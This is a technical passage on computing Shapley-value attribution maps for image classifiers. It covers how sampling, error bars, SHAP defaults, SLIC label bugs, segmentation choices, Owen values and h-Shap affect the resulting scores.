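Random orders have a different advantage when v is a sum of separate parts that do not interact, as when one group of segments affects the score independently of the others. A single order then gives each group the correct total, and only the division within the group is uncertain. Kernel SHAP lacks this property. In a five-player example, one order and its reverse gave the first player its exact value, −0.815, while Kernel SHAP gave −0.859 after 100 paired samples.

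Evidence from images is scarcer. *Approximating the Shapley Value Without Marginal Contributions* (2024), by Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, includes a test on ResNet18, a network trained on ImageNet. They divided each image into only 14 superpixels so that they could run all 16,384 coalitions and compare the estimates with the exact values. Their method estimates the two means in the calculation above (0.800 and 0.283 for the head) separately for each coalition size, and each query updates one of these means for every segment. The version that avoids drawing the same coalition twice did about as well as Kernel SHAP, and both clearly beat averaging over random orders.

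The method's attraction is a guaranteed limit on its variance. With n segments and a budget of T queries, the variance of its basic form is at most a constant times log n/(T − n). This bound holds for any budget large enough to complete a short warm-up, whereas the proofs for Kernel SHAP apply as the number of samples approaches infinity. No one can repeat the ResNet18 test with 50 segments, because computing the exact values would be infeasible.

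### Putting an error bar on a score

An attribution map normally shows each score as if it were exact. Covert and Lee give a simple way to estimate its uncertainty. The program divides the queries into batches, runs the regression on all the queries and on each batch separately, and measures the variance of the batch estimates. With n queries in total and m in each batch, the variance of the final score is about m/n times the variance among the batch estimates.

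Suppose that 5,000 queries are split into ten batches of 500, and that the ten estimates of one segment's score have a standard deviation of 0.03. The standard error of the final score is then 0.03 × √(500/5,000), or about 0.0095, and a 95% interval extends about 0.02 on either side. A segment with a score of 0.04 is therefore distinguishable from zero. The two separate error bars are not enough to determine whether it ranks above a segment with a score of 0.03, because errors in the scores of one map are correlated. It is better to compute the difference between the two scores in each batch and put the error bar on that difference.

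The batches must not be too small. A regression with 50 segments needs at least 49 suitably different masks to have a solution, and with only slightly more, its estimates are far noisier than the 1/n rule predicts. Splitting a budget of 1,000 masks into ten batches would therefore give a misleading error bar. Running the whole procedure several times with different random seeds avoids the problem but takes more computation. Runs with the same seed give identical results, so their agreement is not evidence of accuracy.

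Mayer and Wüthrich derive a formula that gives the error bars from a single run. In a test with four players, it matched the variation across 1,000 repeated runs, even when each run sampled only 256 coalitions. But four players have only 14 coalitions apart from the empty and the full one, so each came up many times in every sample. The formula still needs testing with 50 segments, where almost every coalition in a sample appears only once.

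Covert and Lee also propose sampling until the largest standard error falls below some fraction, for example 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If the gap in the example is 0.20 and the largest standard error is 0.0095, the ratio is almost 5%. By the 1/n rule, reaching 1% would take about 112,500 queries. A looser target is often enough for a map that only has to show which two or three regions stand out.

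Some software does this automatically. The R package kernelshap calculates standard errors from successive estimates and uses the same ratio to test for convergence, as its source file *utils kernelshap* shows. According to RDocumentation's *shapr*, the January 2025 release of another R package added convergence detection and a reweighted form of Kernel SHAP meant to converge faster. SHAP's KernelExplainer, the Python routine used in the strawberry demonstration, returns scores without error bars, so its users have to repeat the run themselves.

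Kernel SHAP's default query budget grows very slowly with the number of segments, M. According to the documentation, it is 2M + 2,048 queries, which is 2,148 for 50 segments (about 43 per segment) and 2,548 for 250 segments (about 10 per segment).

### Why most segments may score exactly zero

Since version 0.47.0, SHAP's KernelExplainer has by default selected only the top ten features before estimating their scores (the documentation lists this setting as "num_features(10)"). With 50 segments, at least 40 will therefore have a score of exactly zero. A zero means only that the selection step dropped the segment, which may well have affected the classifier.

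If the selection keeps two segments in the dog example and drops the grass, the regression divides the whole 0.90 between the head (0.55) and the body (0.35). Painting the hidden segments a green that the classifier treated exactly like grass produced the same map, but in that case hiding the grass had no effect, whereas here it does. A reader can't tell the two cases apart from the map, or detect the omission by checking the sum, because the scores still add up correctly.

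Older versions also selected features by default. Their "auto" setting used the Akaike information criterion, which weighs a better fit against the number of terms, whenever the program had run less than 20% of all possible coalitions. With 50 segments that is always the case. The switch to ten features was planned for version 0.29, according to a warning in an example report that Contextual AI made with an old copy of SHAP, but the current documentation lists it under 0.47.0. So two people who run the same code on the same photograph can get different maps if they have different versions of SHAP.

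Users who want a score for every segment can ask for as many features as there are segments. In Alibi, another package with a Kernel SHAP routine, they can turn feature selection off by setting it to 0 or False, according to the documentation. The same number of queries must then determine all 50 scores, so the small ones may be mostly noise. Error bars can show this noise, which is hidden when feature selection sets scores to zero.

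### Segment counts and segment labels

SLIC treats the requested number of segments only as a target, so the number it returns can also differ from the number the regression assumes. If a program requests 50 segments and assumes it got 50, but SLIC returns 46, four columns in the table of ones and zeros correspond to nothing in the picture. These extra columns have a true Shapley value of zero and don't change the true values of the real segments, but they add noise to the estimates. If SLIC returns more than 50, the extra segments stay visible in every masked image. Counting the labels after clustering, as DIANNA does, prevents both problems.

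A numbering mismatch causes a worse problem. SLIC labels every pixel with the number of its segment. In scikit-image's implementation, documented in *skimage.segmentation*, the numbers start at 1 by default. DIANNA's *Source code for kernelshap_image* keeps that default, but its masking function counts from 0. With n segments, the function can hide only pixels labelled 0 to n − 1. No pixel is labelled 0, so the first column hides nothing, and the segment labelled n is never hidden.

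The function that draws the heat map gives segment k the score in position k − 1, counting positions from 0. But the column in that position hid segment k − 1, so each segment receives the score of the segment numbered just before it, except segment 1, which receives the score of the column that hid nothing.

For the dog, let the head be segment 1, the body 2 and the grass 3. The grass then stays visible throughout, and the regression correctly finds 0 for the empty column, 0.55 for the head and 0.35 for the body. The heat map assigns these scores as follows:

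| Segment | Score with the grass always visible | Score on the heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Head (1) | 0.55 | 0 |
| Body (2) | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Grass (3) | none, never hidden | 0.35 |

In the map, the head now appears irrelevant and the grass appears important. The scores add up to 0.90, as they should. In a real photograph, consecutively numbered segments are often next to each other, so the map may look like a plausible but slightly blurred explanation.

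Numbering SLIC's segments from 0 makes the masking function hide the right segments, but the heat map still takes each score from the position before. The first segment gets the last segment's score, because Python treats position −1 as the last item in a list. Keeping the labels that start at 1 and making the masking function hide label j + 1 for column j solves both problems. The SLIC program documented in VLFeat's *C API* numbers its regions from 0, so code that works with one SLIC program can fail with another.

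A fake classifier exposes this kind of mistake in a few seconds. It returns 1 if one chosen segment is intact and 0 otherwise. A correct program gives that segment a score of 1 and all the others 0. If the colour appears on the neighbouring segment, or nowhere, the labels are misaligned. Running the test on the first segment and then the last also catches a segment that the program never hides.

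## How pixels are clustered into segments, and how the clustering changes the scores

Each segment gets a single Shapley value, so an attribution map can only compare segments that were defined in advance. Most programs define them from the image alone, before running the classifier on any masked versions. The usual algorithms group pixels by colour and position, while some newer methods outline objects.

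### How SLIC draws segments

The strawberry demonstration used SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), which Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011) adapted from k-means in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*. K-means is a standard method that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves every centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. In SLIC, each point is a pixel, with two coordinates for its position and three for its colour in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match how different two colours look.

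For an image of N pixels and k requested segments, the steps are:

1. Place k centres on a regular grid, S = √(N/k) pixels apart. Shift each one to the least varied spot in the 3 by 3 pixels around it, so that it doesn't start on an edge.
2. Assign every pixel to the nearest centre. To save time, consider only centres whose search window, a square with sides of 2S, contains the pixel.
3. Move each centre to the mean colour and position of its pixels.
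4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Ten rounds are enough for most images.
5. Reattach stray pixels. Clustering can leave fragments cut off from the rest of their segment, and SLIC gives them the label of a nearby one.

The distance in step 2 combines colour and position:

D = √( d_c² + (d_s/S)² · m² )

Here d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in pixels, and m is a setting called compactness. Suppose S is 32, which is about right for 50 segments in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. A pixel on a dog's ear lies 8 pixels from a centre on the grass, with a colour difference of 20, and 24 pixels from a centre on the dog, with a colour difference of 5. With m = 10, the combined distance is 20.2 to the grass centre and 9.0 to the dog centre, so the pixel joins the dog. With m = 40, the distances are 22.4 and 30.4, so the pixel joins the grass. The pixel switches from the dog to the grass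 when m reaches about 27.

A high compactness therefore gives squarish segments that cut across outlines, while a low one gives ragged segments that follow them. *A comprehensive review and new taxonomy on superpixel segmentation* (Barcelos, Belém and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trade-off across superpixel methods. The best value of m depends on the contrast of the image and the shapes in it, so the documentation of scikit-image, whose default is 10, recommends trying powers of ten from 0.01 to 100.

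The requested number of segments sets the grid spacing S, so asking for 250 instead of 50 reduces S from 32 pixels to 14. This number also affects which objects can get their own segment, because scikit-image by default removes segments smaller than half the expected size. With 50 requested segments, the expected size is about 1,000 pixels, so an object of 20 by 20 pixels ends up inside a larger segment however much its colour stands out.

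The third setting, sigma, blurs the image before clustering so that noise and fine texture affect the borders less. It is off by default. DIANNA's *kernelshap_image* lets users set all three values, and they need to report them, along with the software version, for others to reproduce a map. In the mailing-list thread *slic segmentation* (2013), a scikit-image user found that an upgrade had changed the segments. The developers had corrected how the program handled compactness, and users who wanted the old segments back also had to set sigma to 1.

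### Other ways to divide an image

Quickshift also works with colour and position. It estimates the density of pixels around each pixel in this five-dimensional space, then links each pixel to the nearest one with a higher density. The links lead to local peaks of density, and pixels that reach the same peak form a segment. The user can limit the length of the links but can't choose the number of segments.

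The Felzenszwalb algorithm treats the image as a network in which each link between neighbouring pixels is weighted by their difference in colour, and it merges regions along the links with the smallest differences. Its segments vary greatly in size with the local contrast. Watershed segmentation starts from a greyscale image in which edges are bright, treats it as a landscape with the edges as ridges, and floods it from chosen markers. Borders form where the floods meet. A plain grid divides the image into cells regardless of its content.

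These algorithms can produce very different numbers of segments. scikit-image's *Comparison of segmentation and superpixel algorithms* applies four of them to one photograph. Felzenszwalb produces 194 segments, SLIC 196 (with 250 requested), watershed 256, and quickshift 695. By default, Kernel SHAP would use about 12 queries per segment for the SLIC segments and about 5 for the quickshift segments.

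The algorithm's name and the requested number of segments are not enough to identify a partition. In *SUPERVISE*, a benchmark of 31 superpixel methods, Walther, Giraud and Clément (2026) show two methods that produced 356 and 427 segments when 350 were requested. They also found that published accuracy figures for SLIC at 500 segments range from 0.946 to 0.959, and they attribute such discrepancies to differences in implementation, settings and reporting.

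Achanta and colleagues compared several segmentation algorithms on 300 photographs in which people had drawn the outlines of objects. With about 500 segments per image, 84% of the drawn outlines lay within two pixels of a segment border for the Felzenszwalb algorithm, 82% for SLIC, and 79% for quickshift. Explanations often use only about 50 segments, so their segment borders miss more of the outlines.

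LIME normally uses the quickshift algorithm to segment images, according to *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021). They found that quickshift's segments are unusable for noisy images, for objects partly hidden behind others, and for patterns such as zebra stripes. Their tool lets the user outline a region by hand or upload a ready-made mask, such as a doctor's marking of a lesion. It then clusters the pixels inside and outside the outline separately, so no segment crosses it.

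Segment Anything (SAM) is a neural network that can outline the object at a given point or inside a given box, or try to outline everything in the picture. When it outlines everything, it returns a list of masks that may overlap, as *ShapBPT* (2026) points out, and it can leave some pixels uncovered. A program that computes Shapley values then needs a rule for pixels that belong to more than one mask or to none.

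Overlaps between masks affect the scores. Suppose SAM returns one mask for a whole car and another for its wheel, and a pixel is visible whenever any mask containing it is revealed. If the classifier outputs 1 when the wheel is visible and 0 otherwise, revealing either mask gives an output of 1. Each mask therefore gets a score of 1/2, although the rest of the car has no effect on the output.

None of these algorithms uses the classifier. Their borders follow colours or objects, while the classifier may respond to a texture or an arrangement that crosses them. (Methods that query the classifier to decide which region to divide further work differently.)

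### How a cut changes the scores

Suppose a classifier adds 0.6 to its score if any part of a dog is visible and 0.4 if the grass is visible. If the dog is one segment and the grass another, each adds the same amount whichever is revealed first, so their Shapley values are 0.6 and 0.4 and the dog ranks first.

If the dog is split into two segments, whichever segment appears first adds 0.6 and the other adds nothing. Each appears before the other in half of the orders, so each scores 0.3. The grass still scores 0.4 and now ranks first, although the photograph and the classifier are the same as before.

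In this example the dog's total stays at 0.6 because the dog and the grass don't interact. When they do, cutting the dog into more segments can change its total as well. Suppose the output is 1 when the whole dog and the grass are visible, and 0 otherwise. Every segment is then necessary, so they all get equal scores that add up to 1. If the dog and the grass are one segment each, the dog gets 1/2. If the dog is cut in two, each of the three segments gets 1/3, and the dog's total rises to 2/3. Cutting the dog into nine pieces would raise its total to 9/10.

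Cutting a segment in two can also lower its total score. Suppose the output is 1 when the grass and any part of the dog are visible, and 0 otherwise. If the dog is a single segment, it and the grass each get 1/2. If the dog is cut in half, the game is the same as the glove market, with the grass as the only left glove. Either half of the dog can replace the other, so each half gets 1/6, for a total of 1/3, and the grass gets 2/3.

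| The classifier's output | Dog whole: dog, grass | Dog cut in two: each half, dog's total, grass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for any part of the dog, plus 0.4 for the grass | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 |
| 1 if the whole dog and the grass are visible | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3, 1/3 |
| 1 if the grass and any part of the dog are visible | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/6, 1/3, 2/3 |

The scores in the table are exact, so taking more samples would not make the two partitions agree. Adding up the scores of a dog's segments doesn't solve the problem either, because in the second and third rows the sum also depends on the partition. Real classifiers probably mix all three kinds of behaviour, so it is hard to guess whether a finer partition will shift credit to the object or to its surroundings.

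### A test of over 300 pipelines

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, split explanation methods into steps and recombined the steps into over 300 pipelines. They ran the pipelines on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, and three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50), which took close to a billion queries.

Each image was divided into either a 7 by 7 grid of squares or about 49 SLIC segments, so the comparison is mainly about the segments' shape, not their number. Each hidden segment faded towards its centre into the average colour of ImageNet images.

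Each map was graded with a ten-step deletion test, run once with the most important pixels removed first and once with the least important removed first. In the second run, the class probability stays high for a long time if the map is good. The grade is the difference between the average probabilities in the two runs, in percentage points.

The table shows the average grades for four scoring rules when every pixel in a segment gets the same score. PDA (prediction difference analysis) scores a segment by the average drop in the output when the segment is hidden. RISE uses the average output when the segment is visible. LIME here is an ordinary linear regression without the method's usual distance weights.

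| Segments | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| SLIC | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |

Replacing the grid with SLIC raised SHAP's grade by 2.9 points, whereas the four rules differed by at most 1.2 points on the same segments. A fifth rule did worse, but Pihlgren and Främling tested it only with masks that hide or show a single segment, so its averages aren't comparable with the others.

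Smoothing the map also raised SHAP's grade, from 14.6 to 16.7 on the grid and from 17.5 to 18.3 with SLIC. In the smoothed map, each pixel's score is an average of nearby segments' scores, weighted by how much the pixel faded when each segment was hidden.

The choice of masks made an even larger difference. Pihlgren and Främling compared random masks, which hide each segment with a probability of one half, to a sequence modelled on Kernel SHAP's default sampling. With 400 masks, SHAP's grade was 22.3 for the random masks and 17.3 for the SHAP-style sequence. With 4,000 masks (8,000 for ResNet-50), the grades were 24.0 and 18.8. With only 50 masks, the SHAP-style sequence gave the higher grade, 13.3 compared to 6.8.

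This result doesn't show that Kernel SHAP samples badly, because the SHAP-style sequence chooses masks differently. The sequence starts with all the masks that hide or show exactly one segment, then those that hide or show two, continuing until the budget runs out. With 49 segments, 2,452 masks have at most two segments hidden or at most two visible, and another 36,848 have exactly three hidden or three visible, so even the first 8,000 masks include no image with between 4 and 45 visible segments. Kernel SHAP, as described earlier, spends the budget left after the sizes it can cover completely on random coalitions of all the remaining sizes.

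The regression equation printed in the paper also applies Kernel SHAP's weights incorrectly. An ordinary regression needs each row of data multiplied by the square root of its weight, but the equation multiplies by the weight itself, which in effect squares the weights. Over all coalitions of 49 segments, this raises the share of the total weight given to images with one segment visible or one hidden from 23% to 99%. The equation also leaves the intercept unweighted. If the code follows the equation, the column labelled SHAP does not contain estimates of Shapley values.

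SLIC still has an advantage over the grid despite this objection, since the other three rules gained between 2.2 and 2.4 points. The exact size of the gain for a correctly weighted Kernel SHAP is less certain, as is whether it would be similar for newer networks or other numbers of segments.

### LIME with segments from Segment Anything

SLIC follows edges better than a grid does, but it still cuts objects into pieces. In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) used whole objects as the segments for LIME instead. Their method, DSEG-LIME, takes all of SAM's masks and discards those under 500 pixels. It sorts the rest into a hierarchy in which, for example, a person contains their clothes, and keeps only the top level. It then adds any leftover pixels to the nearest segment.

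They tested it on 100 images, three of them artificial, using the network EfficientNetB4. They adjusted SLIC, quickshift, Felzenszwalb and watershed to give similar numbers of segments, with an average of 21 per image. LIME hid segments by filling each one with its own mean colour, which conceals little when a segment is small and evenly coloured. Each explanation consisted of up to three of the highest-scoring segments.

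Hiding the explanation changed the predicted label in 72 images with SAM's segments and in 39 with SLIC's. The gap was much smaller when only the explanation was visible. The label then stayed the same in 77 images with SAM, 74 with SLIC and 79 with watershed.

Keeping objects whole probably accounts for much of this. If SLIC spreads a dog over five segments and the explanation contains three of them, the classifier may still recognize the dog from the other two when those three are hidden. When Knab and colleagues divided the top-scoring objects into parts and ran LIME again, hiding the explanation changed the label in 45 images instead of 72, although the explanations were almost the same size.

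On a version of the deletion test that stops when the label changes, DSEG-LIME did worse than LIME with SLIC, scoring 1.12 against 0.81, where lower is better. With DSEG segments, three modified forms of LIME scored between 0.44 and 0.50, so how well the segments do on the test depends on how the explanation method scores them. These figures can't simply be applied to SHAP, which scores segments differently.

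Knab and colleagues also showed 87 people explanations of 20 of the images and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the highlighted regions explained the predicted label. SAM's segments averaged 4.16, Felzenszwalb's 3.25, SLIC's 3.01, watershed's 2.59 and quickshift's 1.99. The raters could not know what the network relied on, so the ratings show that people find whole objects clearer, but not that SAM's maps are more faithful to the network.

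SAM can fail to divide an image at all. It treated an image of a hermit crab against sand of a similar colour as one segment, while SLIC still divided it. An explanation with only one segment can't show where the evidence is. SHAP would give that segment the whole difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and blank images.

### A shortcut in scanned documents

In scanned documents, the meaningful units are lines and blocks of text. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to sort scanned pages into 16 types and used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared segments from quickshift and SLIC with grids and with the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text.

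| Segments | Agreement between runs | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

The first column of figures is the rank correlation between the scores from repeated runs with different random masks. (The figure of 0.13 for the grid comes from the paper's table, while its text gives 0.389.)

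The number of segments explains much of the better agreement, which Telnoff and colleagues attribute to segments that match the structure of the page. Their most stable explanations came from the 4 by 4 grid, which ignores the text. When they combined the text boxes with increasingly fine grids, agreement fell from 0.84 for a 4 by 4 grid to 0.62 for a 30 by 10 grid. Fewer segments mean fewer scores to estimate, so the same number of masks gives steadier results. This should hold for Kernel SHAP too.

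The number of segments is a weaker objection to their other finding, which concerns a shortcut. Many pages in this collection carry identification codes that reveal the type of document. Earlier studies had found that networks rely on these codes and that covering them lowers accuracy considerably. In a sample of 60 pages, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15. With SLIC, a segment containing the code was among the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages, and on the other 10 its average rank was about 39.

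Their explanation is that SLIC merges the small code with the area around it, which dilutes its importance. But merging alone can't lower the code's Shapley value if the added pixels are irrelevant, because a segment that never changes v can join another without altering that segment's score. The score could fall if the added pixels counted against the class, or if SLIC cut the code into several pieces, as it did on at least one page. The pieces would then share the credit, like the two halves of the dog. Painting a larger patch of white paper black may also affect the network.

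Telnoff and colleagues don't report covering the codes on those 15 pages to check whether the network depended on them. Given the earlier studies, it probably did on many of those pages. The practical risk with SHAP is still that a user who sees the code ranked 39th is unlikely to suspect a shortcut.

### Shapley values for whole objects

Explain Any Concept (Sun et al., 2023) combines the Segment Anything Model (SAM) with Shapley values. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023), SAM first divides the image into "concepts". The method then computes the scores using a lightweight surrogate model, made for that one image, in place of the classifier. This saves time, but the scores describe the surrogate, so their accuracy depends on how closely it matches the classifier.

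Knab and colleagues compared Explain Any Concept with their own method, DSEG-LIME, on 50 images and a ResNet. Hiding the segments in the explanation changed the predicted label in 38 images for Explain Any Concept, 27 for DSEG-LIME and 18 for LIME with SLIC. Showing only those segments preserved the label in 35, 20 and 21 images, respectively. Explain Any Concept took about 40 times as long as DSEG-LIME, and it doesn't work with every classifier because it uses the network's internal representations.

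Both of the leading methods use SAM, so the difference between them must come from something else, such as the scoring or the surrogate. The comparison also omits Shapley values for SLIC segments, the most important case here, so it doesn't show how much SHAP gains from using whole objects as segments.

*LCE* (2024) applies the same idea to ultrasound images but without a surrogate, because a surrogate can make the explanation less faithful. When two concepts overlap by more than 90%, it discards the smaller one. Smaller overlaps remain, so the car-and-wheel problem can still arise. The choice of background was also a problem because the network diagnosed an all-black image as benign with a probability of 96%.

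*VALE* (2024) reverses the order by running SHAP first and then prompting SAM to outline the object at the highest-scoring point. This produces a clean outline that a language model can describe, but the outline can cover more of the image than the scores support. If the SHAP scores indicate that a classifier relied on a wheel, SAM may outline the whole car.

### Should segments match human concepts?

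Using whole objects as segments avoids splitting an object's credit among redundant pieces, as happened to the dog in the first example. It also produces fewer segments, so the same number of queries gives more accurate estimates. Scores such as 0.6 for the dog and 0.4 for the grass are easier to understand than 50 coloured patches.

Segments that make sense to people may not match the features the classifier uses, and Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an intuitive explanation may not reflect how the model works. In one of their examples, EfficientNetB4 labelled a cross between a horse and a zebra as a zebra. When they used whole objects as segments, the explanation highlighted the entire animal, which would have fitted the label "horse" equally well. The explanation singled out the striped areas only after they divided the animal into parts.

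Even when a segment is well drawn, its score doesn't show which of its properties the classifier used. Hryniewska and colleagues outlined a mole in a photograph of skin and changed the mole's colour. The network's prediction changed from a mole (55%) to a benign keratosis (99.8%). A high score for the mole's segment could have meant that the network relied on its colour, shape or border.

The survey of SAM warns against explaining a medical image in terms of unrelated concepts such as cats or trains. A less obvious problem is that no segment may match what the classifier uses. *ShapBPT* criticizes Explain Any Concept for this, because that method's results depend on SAM having found every relevant region at the start. SLIC has the same weakness, though it divides the whole image and doesn't favour recognizable objects.

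The text boxes revealed the shortcut in the documents because it was a piece of text. If the network had relied on a stamp or a dark margin outside every box, the map could not have included a score for it. Someone looking for unknown shortcuts therefore has reason to distrust any single partition, especially one that contains only the things a person expects to matter.

Object segments are the better choice for finding which object in a scene supports a label, provided someone has checked the outlines. To find what a classifier responds to within an object, or to discover shortcuts, running SHAP on at least two partitions of different kinds and sizes is safer. If the scores for a region differ between partitions, the user can hide only that region and query the classifier again. On the scanned pages, covering the identification code would take one query per page.

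## Nested segments and the Owen value

A program can build a tree of nested regions, with the whole image at the top, instead of fixing all the segments in advance. It scores a few large regions first and divides a region further only if revealing it changes the classifier's output a lot. The scores are usually Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups.

### How grouping changes the average

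The game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced the Owen value in 1977. As *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains, it is the same average as the Shapley value, but taken only over the orders in which the members of each group directly follow one another.

Suppose the classifier outputs 1 when the whole dog and the grass are visible and 0 otherwise, and the dog is cut into a left and a right half. In each order, the segment that appears last gets the whole 1. If the two halves form a group, the Owen value excludes the two of the six orders in which the grass comes between them. The grass is last in two of the remaining four orders and each half is last in one, so the grass gets 1/2 and each half gets 1/4. The dog's total is 1/2, the same as before the cut.

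The Owen values of a group's segments always add up to the Shapley value that the group would get as a single player. He, Shan and Zhou (2025) credit this property to a 1992 paper by Eyal Winter in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, where they also give a formula for the Owen value in terms of Harsanyi dividends. The Owen value splits each dividend equally among the groups involved, then splits each group's share equally among its segments that are involved, whereas the Shapley value splits the dividend equally among all the segments that produce it.

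In the photograph with a head, a body and grass, grouping the head and body changes only the split of the three-way dividend of −0.10. The grass gets half of it instead of a third. The scores become 0.525 for the head, 0.325 for the body and 0.05 for the grass, compared to Shapley values of 0.517, 0.317 and 0.067. The head and body add up to 0.85, which is the dog's score when it was a single segment.

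The Owen value keeps efficiency, so the scores still add up to the total change in v, and a segment that never changes v still gets zero. But interchangeable segments are sure of equal scores only if they belong to the same group. When the whole dog and the grass are all necessary, the grass and the left half of the dog have exactly the same effect on v, yet one gets 1/2 and the other 1/4. These numbers are no longer the Shapley values of the three segments, and they depend on who is grouped with whom:

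| The output is 1 when | No groups (Shapley): left half, right half, grass | Dog's halves grouped | Left half grouped with grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole dog and the grass are visible | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| the grass and any part of the dog are visible | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4, 0, 3/4 |

When the dog's two halves are grouped, the segments get the same scores for both classifiers, although one classifier needs both halves and the other needs only one. When the left half is grouped with the grass instead, the right half ranks first for the classifier that needs both halves and gets zero for the one that needs only one. That zero is misleading, since the right half can replace the left one completely. The right half would change the output only if it were added after the grass and before the left half, and this grouping rules out that order.

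When cutting a segment changes the ranking, grouping the pieces doesn't always restore it. For the classifier that adds 0.6 for any part of the dog and 0.4 for the grass, each half of the dog still gets 0.3. The grass therefore outranks both halves, and the dog comes first only if the reader compares group totals.

### SHAP's Partition explainer

SHAP's Partition explainer applies this idea to a tree with many levels. Strictly speaking, the value for groups inside groups is the Winter value, which requires the members of every group at every level to appear together. This distinction appears in a proposed change to the SHAP code on GitHub, but the documentation and most papers use "Owen value" for both single-level and nested groups.

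The tree that SHAP builds for images ignores their content. It halves the image along its longer side, halves each of the resulting rectangles in the same way, and continues down to single pixels. To score the rectangles, the explainer uses a recursion that *ShapBPT* writes out for trees in which every region T has two parts, T₁ and T₂. For a pixel i in T₁,

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁)

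where Q is the set of pixels outside T that are already visible. The formula averages over two situations, one with the neighbouring part T₂ hidden and one with it visible. When the program stops dividing a region T, every pixel in it gets an equal share of v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q).

Suppose the probability of "dog" is 0.05 for the blank image and 0.95 for the original. The program cuts the image in half and queries the classifier with only one half visible at a time. The classifier returns 0.35 for the left half and 0.75 for the right. The left half adds 0.30 when the right half is hidden and 0.20 when it is visible, for an average of 0.25. The right half adds 0.70 when the left half is hidden and 0.60 when it is visible, for an average of 0.65.

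After these two queries, the program has four items it could refine, since each half can be added with the other half hidden or visible. It picks the item with the largest product of weight and absolute change in output. The weight is 1/2 here and halves with every further cut. The right half with nothing else visible has the highest priority (0.70 × 1/2), so the program cuts it next and makes two more queries on its parts.

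In an older copy of SHAP's *_partition.py*, the default budget is 500 queries. Two go to the original and the blank image, which leaves enough for 249 cuts. When the budget runs out, the program spreads each undivided rectangle's credit evenly over its pixels.

Every cut turns one item into four, so scores for a balanced tree of depth d take 2(4^d − 1)/3 queries, apart from the original and the blank image. (The formula printed in *ShapBPT* has d − 1 in the exponent, which contradicts its own recurrence, but the order of growth, 4^d, is right.) Such a tree has 2^d regions at the bottom, so the cost grows with the square of their number:

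| Rectangles | Queries for their exact Owen values |
|---|---|
| 16 | 170 |
| 32 | 682 |
| 64 | 2,730 |
| 128 | 10,922 |

Owen values take far fewer queries than exact Shapley values, but 500 queries spread evenly would still not be enough to score 32 rectangles, and scoring every pixel of a 224 by 224 image would take about 1.7 billion. With a limited budget, the map can be detailed only where the splitting rule sends the queries. SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer* sets the budget at 5,000.

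The rule can overlook a region whose parts cancel out. If a rectangle contains a dog's face that adds 0.3 and a cat's face that subtracts 0.3, revealing the whole rectangle changes nothing. The rectangle then goes to the back of the queue, and the map may show it as blank. When the user asks for several classes at once, the class whose output changes most sets the priority, so a map of "dog" can depend on which other classes were requested.

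The Partition explainer's error comes from stopping early, not from sampling coalitions at random as Kernel SHAP does. Repeated runs differ only in how they break ties, so their agreement doesn't show how large the error is. Doubling the budget and comparing the maps is a better test of whether the scores have settled.

SHAP's documentation notes that group totals have the advantage of not depending on what the classifier does when a set of closely related features is partly hidden. For a photograph, this helps only if the tree keeps related pixels together. It doesn't do so for a dog in the middle of a square picture, because the first two levels of cuts divide the dog among four quarters.

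### h-Shap

*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2021) introduces h-Shap for classifiers that detect something small that can appear anywhere in an image, such as an infected cell in a blood smear. h-Shap divides the image into four quadrants and computes their exact Shapley values, which takes 16 queries to the classifier. It discards every quadrant whose Shapley value doesn't exceed a threshold and repeats the process on the others until the regions reach a minimum size chosen by the user. The surviving regions all get the same score in the final map.

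The method relies on the classifier outputting 1 whenever at least one relevant feature is visible, and 0 otherwise. If it does, any quadrant that scores zero contains nothing relevant and can be discarded. The exact Shapley values are then 1/k for each of the k relevant pixels and zero for the rest. h-Shap computes these values in at most 16 × k × log₄(n) queries for an image of n pixels. For one relevant pixel in a 1,024 by 1,024 image, that is at most 160 queries.

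The assumption excludes the classifier that needs both the dog and the grass. If they lie in different quadrants, each of those quadrants gets 1/2, and h-Shap keeps both after the first round. But when it examines the parts of one quadrant, it hides everything outside that quadrant. With the grass hidden, no part of the dog raises the output above zero, and the same is true of the grass with the dog hidden. h-Shap therefore discards every part and returns an empty map.

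Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on three tasks that fit the assumption: finding crosses among coloured shapes, malaria parasites of one developmental stage in blood smears, and green lights in street scenes. Its maps matched the marked objects more closely than those of the other Shapley-based methods, including the Partition explainer, and it was 10 to 100 times faster. Only Grad-CAM, which builds a map from a network's internal activations and gradients, was faster, but its maps were less accurate.

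The minimum size has to suit the object. In the malaria images, the map broke down when the regions shrank to 5 by 5 pixels, because the network could not recognize a cell from such a small piece. Objects that cross the border between quadrants can also cause problems. Teneggi and colleagues suggest averaging over shifted grids, or replacing the quadrants with regions that follow the image.

### ShapBPT

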